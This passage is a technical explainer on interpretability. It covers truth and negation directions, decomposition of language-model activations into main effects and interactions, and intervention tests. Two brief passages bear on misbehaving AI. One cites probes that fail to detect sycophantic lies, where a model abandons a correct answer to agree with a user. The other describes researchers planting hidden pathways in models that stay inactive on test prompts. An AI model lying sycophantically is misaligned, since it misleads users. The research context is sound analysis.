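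Lu did not change any activations, so the experiments can't show whether a model uses *W*<sub>meta</sub> when it judges an answer. The direction might reflect familiarity or fluency that accompanies the judgement. Patel and colleagues intervened on a similar pair of concepts, uncertainty and correctness, in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026). They sorted SAE features by whether each tracked uncertainty, incorrectness or both. Suppressing the features for uncertainty alone reduced accuracy, whereas suppressing most of those for incorrectness alone changed almost nothing. Suppressing the features that tracked both improved accuracy by 1.1%. If the same holds for self-judgement, a pure correctness direction might be readable but have little influence on the output.

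### Truth and negation

A plain statement that a city is in a country is true exactly when the city and country match, but adding "not" makes it true exactly when they don't. Researchers can write as many of these negated statements as they like, which makes truth and negation the best-studied two-by-two design for language models.

Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that truth classifiers trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure with a model of the activations:

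activation ≈ *μ* + *τt*<sub>G</sub> + *τpt*<sub>P</sub>

Here *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, *p* is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones, and *μ* is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity. In the four-cell formula, the general direction *t*<sub>G</sub> is the main effect of truth, and the sign-changing direction *t*<sub>P</sub> is the interaction between truth and polarity. A probe trained on plain statements therefore fails on negated ones when *t*<sub>P</sub> dominates.

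Schouten and Bloem (*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, 2025) replicated the result on Llama-2-7B without giving their method any truth labels. For each city, they wrote one statement that it is in the right country, one that it is in a wrong country, and the negation of each. They took all six pairs of these statements and looked for directions in which the differences within pairs were large relative to the overall variation. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements naming the right country from those naming a wrong one, and the third separated plain statements from negated ones.

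No single pair of the four statements isolates truth, because any two differ in exactly two of the three properties. Replacing France with Japan changes truth and the match, while inserting "not" changes truth and polarity. The two true statements differ in the match and polarity. Comparing two cells therefore always mixes two directions, and separating all three directions requires all four cells.

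Since truth is the product of the match and polarity labels, the model may compute it from those two. This would explain why Poulis and colleagues found that the sign-changing direction dominates in early layers and the general one later. Other work on negation fits this order. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a consistent "not" direction in early layers. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) tested a negation direction computed from English text in four languages. Across these languages, adding the direction reversed polarity in 48 to 100% of cases, and removing it did so in 77 to 99%. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a similar two-part computation for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model computes whether the two sentences describe the same event and combines the result with their relative polarity. However, these experiments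 used different models and tasks, and none traced the whole computation for statements about cities.

### Whether there is one truth direction

The general direction of Bürger and colleagues suggests that models have a single representation of truth that applies to every kind of statement. Success on both plain and negated statements is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Let *t*<sub>plain</sub> and *t*<sub>neg</sub> be the truth directions for the two kinds, both of length *L*. On their sum, the average score of true plain statements exceeds that of false ones by

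*t*<sub>plain</sub> · (*t*<sub>plain</sub> + *t*<sub>neg</sub>) = *L*²(1 + cos)

where cos is the cosine between the two directions. The gap for negated statements is the same. It is positive unless the directions are exactly opposite, so even two unrelated directions at right angles add up to one that scores true statements higher in both groups. This is how the general direction of Vicidomini could work on negated statements although the conditional directions partly opposed each other. In *Social Priors* (2026), a general direction fitted to Qwen3-32B with Bürger's method had an AUC of 1.0 within plain statements and within negated ones, which is also compatible with either account.

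Transfer to cells not used in fitting is stronger evidence. The middle-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues transferred to negated statements, and probes trained on single sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", reached a mean AUC of 0.96 on simple factual statements at layer 25. Other transfers failed. For example, a probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of 0.57 on the same task with five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. For simple factual statements, adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt produced probe directions almost at right angles to those found without it.

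Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked on the others. All the probes did poorly, with AUCs of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

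That second dataset is a conflict test of literal truth against the user's expectation. A probe that followed only literal truth would score near 0, and one that followed only expectation would score near 1. A score near 0.5 could mean the probe responds to both or to neither. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest statements had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary ones. As with Lu's correctness direction, this low score does not show that truth is absent, because the training labels had reversed true and false, so a probe that had partly learned literal truth would score below 0.5.

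Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it performed well on each. They take this as proof that a general direction exists and that probes trained on a single domain merely fail to find it. The result has the same weakness as the sum of *t*<sub>plain</sub> and *t*<sub>neg</sub>, because a classifier can combine several specific directions into one that works wherever it has training data. Ying and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation of their steering results on Llama-3.1-8B. Most domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, by an average of 0.05 in log probability, while general directions reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which disadvantages a direction that also has to cover sycophancy.

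Low cosines between probes are not good evidence against a shared direction either, because an ordinary cosine includes thousands of dimensions along which the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by the covariance of the test data, and this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. On a mixture of two fact datasets, Vicidomini found an AUC of 0.638 for the dominant direction of the true-minus-false differences and 0.841 for a linear probe. A linear probe also scores statements along one direction, so the gap shows only that the dominant direction was not the best one for reading truth. It does not establish Vicidomini's interpretation that truth occupies more dimensions in mixed material.

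Training might produce a shared representation if true statements in the data tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, because knowing whether the text so far is true then helps to predict what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern, and a linear separation of true from false emerged. Later training can alter such a representation. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on four of the five statement types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

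Whether one truth direction exists therefore depends partly on the standard. In the models tested, a single direction can distinguish true from false statements across many domains. The evidence is much weaker that a model computes truth once and uses the same representation everywhere, since how well a direction transfers varies with layer, task and prompt.

### Rare and unusual conflicts

Giving every cell equal weight removes the effect of label correlation, but it makes the result depend heavily on the smallest cell. For Qwen2.5-7B on Math, the 168 rejected correct answers are under 4% of Lu's sample. If activations vary equally within all cells, these answers contribute about two-thirds of the sampling variance of each main effect. Small cells also make test results less precise. In one check on MMLU, OLMo-3-7B had 857 endorsed wrong answers and 4 rejected correct ones. The 95% confidence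 interval for the AUC of the self-judgement direction from Math ran from 0.504 to 0.984.

That imbalance came from a change in the question. Lu first asked the models to judge answers with "Yes" or "No", and OLMo-3-7B rejected 70 correct answers and endorsed 128 wrong ones. When Lu asked for the letters X and Y instead, swapping their meanings and averaging the results, OLMo rejected 4 correct answers and endorsed 857 wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B shifted the other way, from rejecting 112 correct answers and endorsing 189 wrong ones to rejecting 260 and endorsing 32. The main pattern remained after the change, but which answers fall in a conflict cell clearly depends on how the analyst asks for the judgement.

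Conflict examples can also differ from each other in ways that neither label describes. For Llama-3.1-8B on Math, rejected correct answers and endorsed wrong answers differed in average length by 1.2 standard deviations, with the question included in the length. Matching the two cells on length kept 37% of the conflict examples and raised the difference between the two AUCs from 0.138 to 0.415. For OLMo-3-7B, the same procedure lowered the difference from 0.334 to 0.198.

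Length is easy to measure once someone thinks of it, but other differences may go unnoticed. Schouten and Bloem examined pairs of answers from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning about causes and effects, that were supposed to differ in truth. The direction with the strongest contrast tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second strongest direction predicted truth with 70% accuracy.

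## Splitting activations into main effects and interactions

Truth and negation fit in a two-by-two table because each has two values. Many features have more than two, such as the month of a date, which has twelve values, or the identity of a word, which has thousands. The four-cell formula still works for such features if each main effect becomes a set of vectors, one for each value. Statisticians call the general version functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA.

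### Two features with many values

Some English words, such as "walk", are nouns in one sentence and verbs in another. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such words to study how language models combine a word with its grammatical class. A model might represent "walk" as a verb by adding a part shared by all uses of "walk" to a part shared by all verbs, or it might also include a part specific to that combination.

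Their grid has a row for each word and a column for each class. Let *M*(*i*,*c*) be the mean activation for word *i* in class *c*. The decomposition takes four steps:

1. Average all the cell means to get the overall average, *μ*.
2. Average each word's means over the classes and subtract *μ* to get the word effect, *α*(*i*).
3. Average each class's means over the words and subtract *μ* to get the class effect, *β*(*c*).
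4. Subtract *μ*, *α*(*i*) and *β*(*c*) from *M*(*i*,*c*) to get the interaction term, *γ*(*i*,*c*).

The result is *M*(*i*,*c*) = *μ* + *α*(*i*) + *β*(*c*) + *γ*(*i*,*c*). Here is a made-up example in which activations have two entries:

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| **walk** | (9, 4) | (7, 0) |
| **run** | (6, 2) | (4, 2) |
| **play** | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |

The overall average is (5, 2). The average for "walk" is (8, 2), so its word effect is (3, 0). The average for nouns is (6, 3), so the class effect for nouns is (1, 1). Adding the two effects to the overall average gives a prediction of (9, 3) for "walk" as a noun. The actual mean is (9, 4), so the interaction term is (0, 1).

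With two classes, the interaction describes how conditional directions differ between words. Going from verb to noun changes the activation by (2, 4) for "walk", (2, 0) for "run" and (2, 2) for "play". The average change is (2, 2), and each noun's interaction term is half of that word's deviation from this average.

### Three features

Three features, *A*, *B* and *C*, give eight parts: the overall average, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used this version for prompts in which a model must apply the interval between two months, or two hours, to a third. Write *φ* for the activation at one combination of values, and E for an average over the features in its subscript. The parts are then:

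- *μ* = E<sub>*ABC*</sub>[*φ*]
- *h*<sub>*A*</sub> = E<sub>*BC*</sub>[*φ*] − *μ*
- *h*<sub>*AB*</sub> = E<sub>*C*</sub>[*φ*] − *μ* − *h*<sub>*A*</sub> − *h*<sub>*B*</sub>
- *h*<sub>*ABC*</sub> = *φ* − *μ* − *h*<sub>*A*</sub> − *h*<sub>*B*</sub> − *h*<sub>*C*</sub> − *h*<sub>*AB*</sub> − *h*<sub>*BC*</sub> − *h*<sub>*CA*</sub>

The formulas for the remaining parts are the same with the letters swapped. The eight parts always add up to *φ* because the last line defines *h*<sub>*ABC*</sub> as what remains after subtracting the other seven. As with four cells, the decomposition holds for any network, so only the sizes and directions of the parts are informative.

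The number of parts doubles with each added feature, and most of the vectors that can vary freely may belong to the highest-order interaction. For example, three months can combine in 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 ways. After subtracting the overall average, the main effects have 33 free vectors, the two-way interactions have 363 and the three-way interaction has 1,331. Fractional designs save work by measuring only some combinations, but this requires assuming that some interactions are negligible.

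### Orthogonal on average, but not in direction

On a balanced grid, any two different parts are orthogonal on average. For example, *h*<sub>*A*</sub> doesn't depend on *B*, and *h*<sub>*AB*</sub> averages to zero over *B*, so their dot product averages to zero over *B* and therefore over the whole grid. The same argument covers every other pair, since one part always depends on a feature that the other doesn't.

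The average squared lengths of the parts therefore add up to the average squared distance of the cell means from the overall average. For the six cell means in the table of three words, the word effect contributes 6, the class effect 2 and the interaction 2/3, so the total is 8.67 and the interaction's share is 7.7%. *GRANITE (2026)*, which compares methods for explaining predictions, gives the general condition for the standard decomposition, which is that the features must vary independently of one another.

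The parts need not point in different directions. The word effect for "walk" is (3, 0) and the class effect for nouns is (1, 1), only 45 degrees apart. Their dot product is 3 for "walk" as a noun and −3 for "walk" as a verb. The signs are reversed for "play", and both products are zero for "run". The average over the six cells is zero, as it must be, but projecting the word effects onto the class direction keeps half of their squared length.

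Orthogonality on average therefore follows from the balanced grid and holds for every network. Whether the directions themselves are orthogonal depends on the network and has to be measured. This determines whether an analyst can remove one feature's direction without disturbing another feature.

### How noise inflates every term

Analysts estimate cell means from a limited number of examples, so each mean contains some error. These errors bias the squared length of an estimated vector upward, because positive and negative errors both become positive when squared. The bias can add up over the hundreds or thousands of entries in an activation.

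Let *σ*² be the variance of activations within a cell, summed over all entries, and let *N* be the total number of examples, spread evenly over the cells. In a two-by-two design, noise adds *σ*²/*N* on average to the squared length of each estimated term. In a larger grid, it adds *kσ*²/*N*, where *k* is the number of vectors in the term that can vary freely. For *I* words and *C* classes, *k* is *I* − 1 for the word effect, *C* − 1 for the class effect and (*I* − 1)(*C* − 1) for the interaction.

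Suppose an analyst has 78 words, two classes and 18 examples in each cell, or 2,808 examples. Of every 100 units of variance in the activations, 19 come from the word, 2 from the class, 7 from the interaction and 72 from scatter within cells. These figures are close to those that Houghton and colleagues found in one language model. This scatter adds 77 × 72 / 2,808, or about 2 units, to the estimated interaction, making it 9 units instead of 7. It adds only 0.03 units to the estimated class effect. If the true interaction were zero, the estimate would still be about 2 units, or 8% of the sum of the three estimated terms.

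Houghton and colleagues remove the bias by dividing each cell's examples into two halves at random and running the whole decomposition on each half. Write the two estimates of an interaction term as *γ* + *e*<sub>1</sub> and *γ* + *e*<sub>2</sub>, where *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are the errors. Their dot product is

*γ*·*γ* + *γ*·*e*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub>·*γ* + *e*<sub>1</sub>·*e*<sub>2</sub>

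The errors are independent and average to zero, so the last three terms also average to zero, leaving the true squared length. Any single estimate is still noisy and can be negative, so Houghton and colleagues repeat the split two hundred times and count a term as present if the resulting interval excludes zero.

The method was tested on 252,000 simulated sets of activations with known interactions. With 24 examples per cell and at least 768 dimensions, an interaction with a true share of 0.100 had a median estimate of 0.101. When the true share was zero, the method reported an interaction in about 5% of cases, as it should. Smaller samples gave less precise estimates. With 10 examples per cell, and with activations of fewer dimensions included, one in twenty simulations with no interaction gave an estimated share above 0.064.

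The correction removes only errors that differ between the halves. If "walk" usually follows "the" as a noun and "to" as a verb, both halves contain the effect of the preceding word, so that effect remains in the interaction term.

### Demixed principal component analysis

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, because single neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to several aspects of a task at once. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, split the firing rates of hundreds of neurons into the same kinds of terms. In one experiment, monkeys felt two vibrations and reported which had the higher frequency. The firing rates had one term that depended only on time, one for the first vibration, one for the monkey's decision, one for the interaction between vibration and decision, and one for noise.

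Demixed principal component analysis then finds a few directions for each part. Let *X* be the matrix of all recorded activity and *X*<sub>*s*</sub> the part due to the stimulus. The method chooses two matrices, a decoder *D* and an encoder *F*, to minimize

‖*X*<sub>*s*</sub> − *FDX*‖²

The decoder *D* reduces the full activity to a few numbers, and the encoder reconstructs the stimulus part from them. Because *D* acts on the full activity, the loss penalizes any decoder that lets through noise or effects of the decision. The solution is to predict *X*<sub>*s*</sub> from *X* by linear regression, then use ordinary principal component analysis to find the few directions that capture most of the variance in the predictions.

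The decoder corresponds to probe weights and the encoder to a difference in means. Kobak and colleagues required orthogonal axes in an earlier version of the method but later dropped the requirement. Of 277 pairs of encoding axes for different parts of the activity, 38 were clearly not orthogonal.

The method needs data from every cell. In an experiment where rats judged mixtures of two smells, the animals made almost no mistakes on pure smells, so Kobak and colleagues had to exclude those trials from the analysis. Having more data points in some cells than in others can also change the correlation between neurons. In a simulated example with two features and no interaction, the activity of two neurons was uncorrelated when every cell contained 10 points, but had a correlation of 0.8 when two of the cells contained 100. Kobak and colleagues solve this by giving every cell mean equal weight.

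They also found interactions that each corresponded to a simple feature. In one task, a monkey saw a square appear in one place and then a second square in either the same or the opposite place. The analysis used the first location and the monkey's same-or-opposite decision as labels and found a strong interaction between them. Together, these labels give the location of the second square, so the interaction was a response to what the monkey had just seen. In a task with rats, the interaction between smell and choice similarly corresponded to reward. As with colour and turn in Othello, a large interaction can be a sign that the analyst has left out a label.

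### Interactions in networks trained on artificial languages

Houghton and colleagues first trained small networks on artificial languages whose structure they controlled. Each language had 60 words, four classes and 400 contexts. Each next-token score was a weighted sum of a word effect, a class effect, a word-by-class interaction and a context effect, and a softmax function converted the scores into probabilities. The researchers varied all four weights, the number of dimensions the interaction occupied, and the width of the network's single hidden layer. They also compared hidden layers with and without a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They ran each setting with five random seeds, for a total of 37,800 training runs.

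In languages with no word-by-class interaction, the ReLU networks still had a detectable interaction in their hidden layer in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The interaction was small. In the widest networks, its median share of the squared length of the three terms was 0.0056. Networks without a ReLU cannot produce such an interaction, because a linear function of a sum is the sum of the separate effects.

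In the four-cell model, a ReLU can create an interaction between two labels. Suppose a hidden unit adds the labels, each coded −1 or +1, and applies a ReLU to the sum. The sum is 2 when both labels are +1 and 0 or −2 otherwise, so the unit outputs 2 in one cell and 0 in the other three. This is the AND of the two labels, which includes an interaction term.

An interaction of this kind doesn't have to affect the network's predictions. The scores for the next token are a linear function of the hidden layer, and the correct scores contain no interaction. The output weights of a network that fits the language well must therefore keep most of the hidden layer's interaction out of the scores. The widest networks fit well, with a median divergence of 0.0016 from the true distribution.

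The interaction's share in a network can also differ greatly from its share in the language. Wider layers represented more of the interaction, and narrow layers lost part of it when it occupied many dimensions. Stronger context effects reduced the interaction's median share from 0.028 to 0.004.

### Words and grammatical classes in language models

Houghton and colleagues then applied the decomposition to six pretrained models. Three were Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text, and three were OPT-BabyLM models, which processed about 3 billion tokens of the kind of language available to children. The sentences came from English collections with grammatical annotations. They kept word forms that occurred at least ten times in each class, which left 78 forms that were both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that were both subjects and objects.

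The table gives single-run estimates for nouns and verbs in the final layer. The first three numeric columns are shares of the combined squared length of the three terms, and the last is the interaction's share of all variation in the activations.

| Model | Word | Class | Interaction | Interaction, share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 0.832 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 4.2% |
| BabyLM 350M | 0.810 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 4.7% |
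| BabyLM 1.3B | 0.843 | 0.049 | 0.108 | 3.2% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.688 | 0.077 | 0.235 | 7.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.656 | 0.095 | 0.248 | 7.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.670 | 0.084 | 0.246 | 6.8% |

Over repeated splits, the median interaction share ranged from 0.096 to 0.245. For subjects and objects, it was between 0.045 and 0.094. At the embedding layer, before the models have processed any context, it was below 0.01 in every case. For nouns and verbs, the interaction was about twice as large in the Pythia models as in the other family, but the two families were trained on different amounts and kinds of text, so the comparison doesn't show why.

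In Pythia 1.4B, the interaction term accounts for about a quarter of the total, roughly three times as much as the class effect. Each word's change from verb to noun combines the shared class effect with that word's own interaction term. The shared part makes up only 0.084 / (0.084 + 0.246), or about 25%, of the squared length of a typical change. If the changes are about equally long, those of two different words have an average cosine of about 0.25, compared with about 0.4 in BabyLM 125M. A direction computed from the noun and verb uses of "walk" would therefore poorly describe the same change in "play".

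The word and class effects pointed in almost orthogonal directions. For nouns and verbs, less than 0.7% of the squared length of the word effects lay along the class direction, so removing that direction would leave the differences between words nearly intact. The overlap is still at least four times what would be expected by chance. The interaction overlapped more with the other terms, with 10.6 to 23.9% of its squared length in the space spanned by the word and class effects, compared with 2.1 to 5.5% expected by chance. Changing a word's class therefore moves its activation partly along directions that also distinguish one word from another.

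To test whether the interaction contains information about class, Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction from the activations, then trained probes to tell the noun uses of a word from its verb uses. The accuracy, averaged over words, was 0.90 for BabyLM 1.3B and 0.94 for Pythia 1.4B. For subjects and objects, it was 0.80 and 0.84. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.50 and 0.52.

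These accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. With two classes, the interaction term for "walk" as a noun is the negative of the one for "walk" as a verb. Any nonzero interaction therefore separates the two uses of a word, and the probe's accuracy mainly shows that this separation is large compared with the variation between contexts. Training the probe on some words and testing it on others would be more informative, because success would mean that groups of words share a class direction in addition to the main effect.

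Nouns and verbs also follow different words, which could produce an interaction without any contribution from the word itself. To test this, Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map, using only words outside the study, to predict a token's activation from that of the previous token. The predictions accounted for 8 to 21% of the interaction in the final layer, and a nonlinear map changed this by at most 0.03. The preceding context alone therefore explains little of the interaction, at least in a form that such maps can detect. The remainder may include ordinary differences in meaning, because a word's noun and verb senses are often only loosely related. An interaction also arose in the artificial languages, without such differences, but it was far smaller.

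### Tasks and tokens

Many steering methods assume that a model's activation is the sum of a part for the task and a part for the current token. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) tested this in small transformers trained from scratch. Each training sequence came from one of three hidden tasks, and the model had to infer which one. The three tasks were loaded dice in one experiment, Markov chains (in which the current token determines the probabilities of the next) in another, and linear regressions with different weights in the last.

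Each cell in this design is a combination of task and current token. Yan and colleagues measured the interaction's share of the variation between cells at the end of long sequences. For regression, where the inputs are continuous, they instead measured the share of explained variance that comes from giving each task its own slopes.

| Tasks | Earliest layer reported | Middle layer | Last layer reported |
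|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Linear regression | below 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.117 |
| Markov chains | below 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.512 |

Activations were therefore close to additive in most layers, but not in the last two layers of the Markov model. The interaction's share was 0.420 in the second-to-last layer and 0.512 in the last, which was the only layer where the interaction was larger than both main effects combined. Noise explains almost none of this, since task and token together accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the final layer, and each cell had about 170 sequences on average.

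The pattern matches what each task requires. The next roll of a die doesn't depend on the current one, so the model can predict it from the task alone. In a Markov chain, the prediction depends on both the task and the current token, and a regression multiplies the input by the task's weights. Models for the last two tasks must therefore combine task and token before the output, and the interaction grows in the final layers.

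Yan and colleagues confirmed the connection with the output by regressing the Markov model's activations on the task, the current token and the model's own output scores. The output scores explained only 4 to 5% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the first two layers, but 86% in the last. The task's own contribution peaked at about 70% in the middle layers and then fell to 42%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the late interaction reflects the prediction of the next token, and so is not a genuine interaction between task and token. But that prediction depends jointly on task and token, so the regression identifies what the interaction represents without showing that it is spurious.

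Additive layers are also convenient for interventions. When Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the activation with a chosen mixture of the three tasks, the model's predictions moved towards that mixture. For the Markov chains, the divergence from the intended predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

### Decomposing outputs instead of activations

The same arithmetic applies to a single number, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) used it to study whether a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the form of the question. The study tested each of 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in formats that included open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. Each combination of fact and format had ten paraphrases, which served as repeated measurements.

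They argue that if a model stored each fact once and used that copy for every format, the log probability of the correct answer should be the sum of a fact effect and a format effect. They tested this prediction at 105 stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, after adjusting the probabilities for guessing. The interaction between fact and format was significant at every stage. Its share of all variation rose from 0.04 early in training to 0.23 in the final model, while the format effect's share fell from 0.84 to 0.03. In the final model, the fact effect accounted for 0.35 of the variation and differences between paraphrases for 0.39.

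Noise inflates the interaction here too. The final test used five formats, so the interaction has 229 × 4 = 916 numbers that can vary freely. If the differences between paraphrases are independent noise, they contribute about 0.03 to the interaction's share, and the corrected value is about 0.20. Some of the remaining interaction may come from effects shared by groups of facts, because Elhelo and colleagues wrote separate paraphrases for each kind of fact in each format. For example, if their multiple-choice questions about musical instruments were unusually hard, the effect on all those facts would count as an interaction between fact and format.

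A harder problem is that log probabilities may not be additive even when the model's computation is. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one is the sum of a fact effect and a format effect. Raising this difference from −2 to 0 raises the log probability of the correct answer by 1.43, but raising it from 0 to 2 adds only 0.57. The same change of format therefore changes the log probability by different amounts for an obscure fact and a familiar one, although the scores contain no interaction. Rejecting an additive model of log probabilities does not, on its own, rule out a single store of facts.

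Elhelo and colleagues have other evidence for separate storage. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, a model that had learned a fact in one format failed to retrieve it in another format it could already handle. They also searched OLMo-2-7B for small sets of attention heads and neurons specific to one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries, disabling such a set reduced accuracy on the target by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search favoured sets with this selectivity, but the researchers measured accuracy on paraphrases that were not used in the search.

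An interaction in the output shows that the combination of features affects behaviour, but the final conversion to probabilities may have created it. If the interaction is in the activations, the network represents the combination differently from the sum of its parts, though later layers may not use that difference. Because an output probability is a single number, decomposing it can't show whether two features' effects lie in separate directions.

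### Why interaction shares are hard to compare

An interaction share is a fraction, and these studies divide by different totals:

| Study | Total used for the share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Houghton and colleagues | Word, class and interaction terms, corrected for noise | 0.25 (nouns and verbs, Pythia 1.4B) |
| Houghton and colleagues, second measure | All variation in the activations | 0.07 (same data) |
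| Yan and colleagues | Variation between cell means | 0.51 (Markov chains, last layer) |
| Elhelo and colleagues | All variation in log probability, including paraphrases | 0.23 (final model) |

Arora and colleagues use another total, the variation across all combinations of months with the wording of the prompt held fixed. This excludes variation between wordings, which would be part of the total in a study of natural text.

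The figures of 0.25 for words and 0.23 for facts have different denominators. As a share of the three systematic terms alone, the interaction is 0.25 for words and 0.38 (0.23 / 0.61) for facts. As a share of all variation, it is 0.07 for words and 0.23 for facts. Even with matching denominators, the comparison is limited because one study measures variation in activations and the other in log probabilities.

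The interaction share also depends on the choice of examples. If Houghton and colleagues had chosen words that differed more, so that the squared length of the word effect doubled, the interaction share in Pythia 1.4B would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.15 with no change in the interaction itself.

Preprocessing can also change the shares. A few dimensions of a transformer's activations have much larger values than the rest, so Houghton and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation. Without this step, the class share for nouns and verbs in Pythia 1.4B rises from 0.086 to 0.124, while the interaction share hardly changes. The overlap between the word effects and the class direction rises from 0.5% to 2.3%.

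To predict whether a direction found at one value of a feature will work at another, it is more useful to divide the interaction by the relevant main effect than to compute either term's share of a total. In Pythia 1.4B, the interaction is 2.9 times as large as the class effect for nouns and verbs, and 1.2 times as large for subjects and objects. These ratios don't depend on how much the words differ from one another or how much the activations vary with context, but they do depend on the layer, the scaling of the dimensions and the words in the sample.

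## Testing whether the model uses interaction terms

To find out whether a model uses an interaction term, researchers need to intervene on the model's activations. The decomposition makes this possible because it splits each activation into parts that they can remove, keep or exchange one at a time.

### Three interventions on one term

In the worked example with four cells, the mean activation for positive science sentences is (1, 2, 3), the interaction term is (0, 0, 3) and the overall average is zero. An analyst can change the interaction term in three ways:

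| Intervention | Edited activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the term | (1, 2, 0) | Whether the output depends on the term |
| Keep only the overall average and the term | (0, 0, 3) | Whether the term is enough to produce the output |
| Shift the term to its value for positive fantasy sentences | (1, 2, −3) | Whether the output follows the term's value |

If subtracting an interaction term lowers accuracy, the model probably depends on the term, unless the edit disrupted the computation in some other way. If accuracy stays the same, the model may not use the term, or it may have the same information at another token position or in another component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backup components in transformers, whose removal has little effect unless the main components are also removed. It finds them by measuring each component's effect twice, with the main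 components present and with them removed. For interaction terms, the equivalent test would subtract two terms together as well as separately.

Even a real drop can understate a term's contribution. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four instruction-tuned models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons step by step, from its natural value through zero to its value for the opposite kind of statement. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those moved against it. These 52 offset part of the signal in the unmodified model. Removing the signal also removes this offset, so the verdict changes by less than the neurons' own contribution.

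When each label has two values, subtracting the interaction term and shifting it both amount to multiplying it by a number. Multiplying by 1 leaves the term unchanged, multiplying by 0 removes it, and multiplying by −1 gives its value in a neighbouring cell. Trying values in between would show whether the output changes gradually.

Keeping only one term raises a different problem, because the model can recompute what the edit removed. Researchers usually edit one token position at one layer, so later layers can still get information about the original words from other positions. The model might therefore score well even if the kept term contributed nothing. Researchers can correct for this by also replacing the activation with the overall average alone, and counting only how much the kept term improves the score over that baseline.

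Shifting a term is the most specific test because it predicts a particular new answer, which is hard to produce by damaging the model. But the model may never produce the edited activation naturally, and none of the edited activations in the table matches a cell mean. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods, including adding a difference in means, create such unnatural activations. These are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can also trigger a computation that plays no role on ordinary inputs and happens to give the expected answer.

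These cases are hard to tell apart. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, and these pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. On a pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to leave activations closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did, so a large distance from natural activations could not be used to detect them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when Liu and Chen deliberately kept the search method away from the main causal directions. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range, so the low figures are only partly reassuring.

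### A calendar task with three months

Arora and colleagues applied all three interventions to a task where the correct answer depends on three words jointly. One of their prompts gives the dates of a conference, 13 January and 13 March, and adds that this is the same time as between 13 May and a date the model must supply. The right next word is "July". Call the three months in the prompt *A*, *B* and *C*. If the months are numbered from 0 to 11, the answer is

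*D* = *C* + (*B* − *A*)

counting on from January again after December. The interval *B* − *A* is not stated in the prompt, so the model has to infer it.

The researchers ran all 1,728 combinations of months in ten wordings that used different names, events and days. They decomposed the activation at the last token after each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, numbered 0 to 31. The unmodified model ranked the correct month first in 62.2% of cases and among its top three in 85.4%. Three months picked at random would include the correct one 25% of the time. The results below use the top-three measure and leave out prompts in which two of the months are the same, because the interaction terms for those prompts are unusually long.

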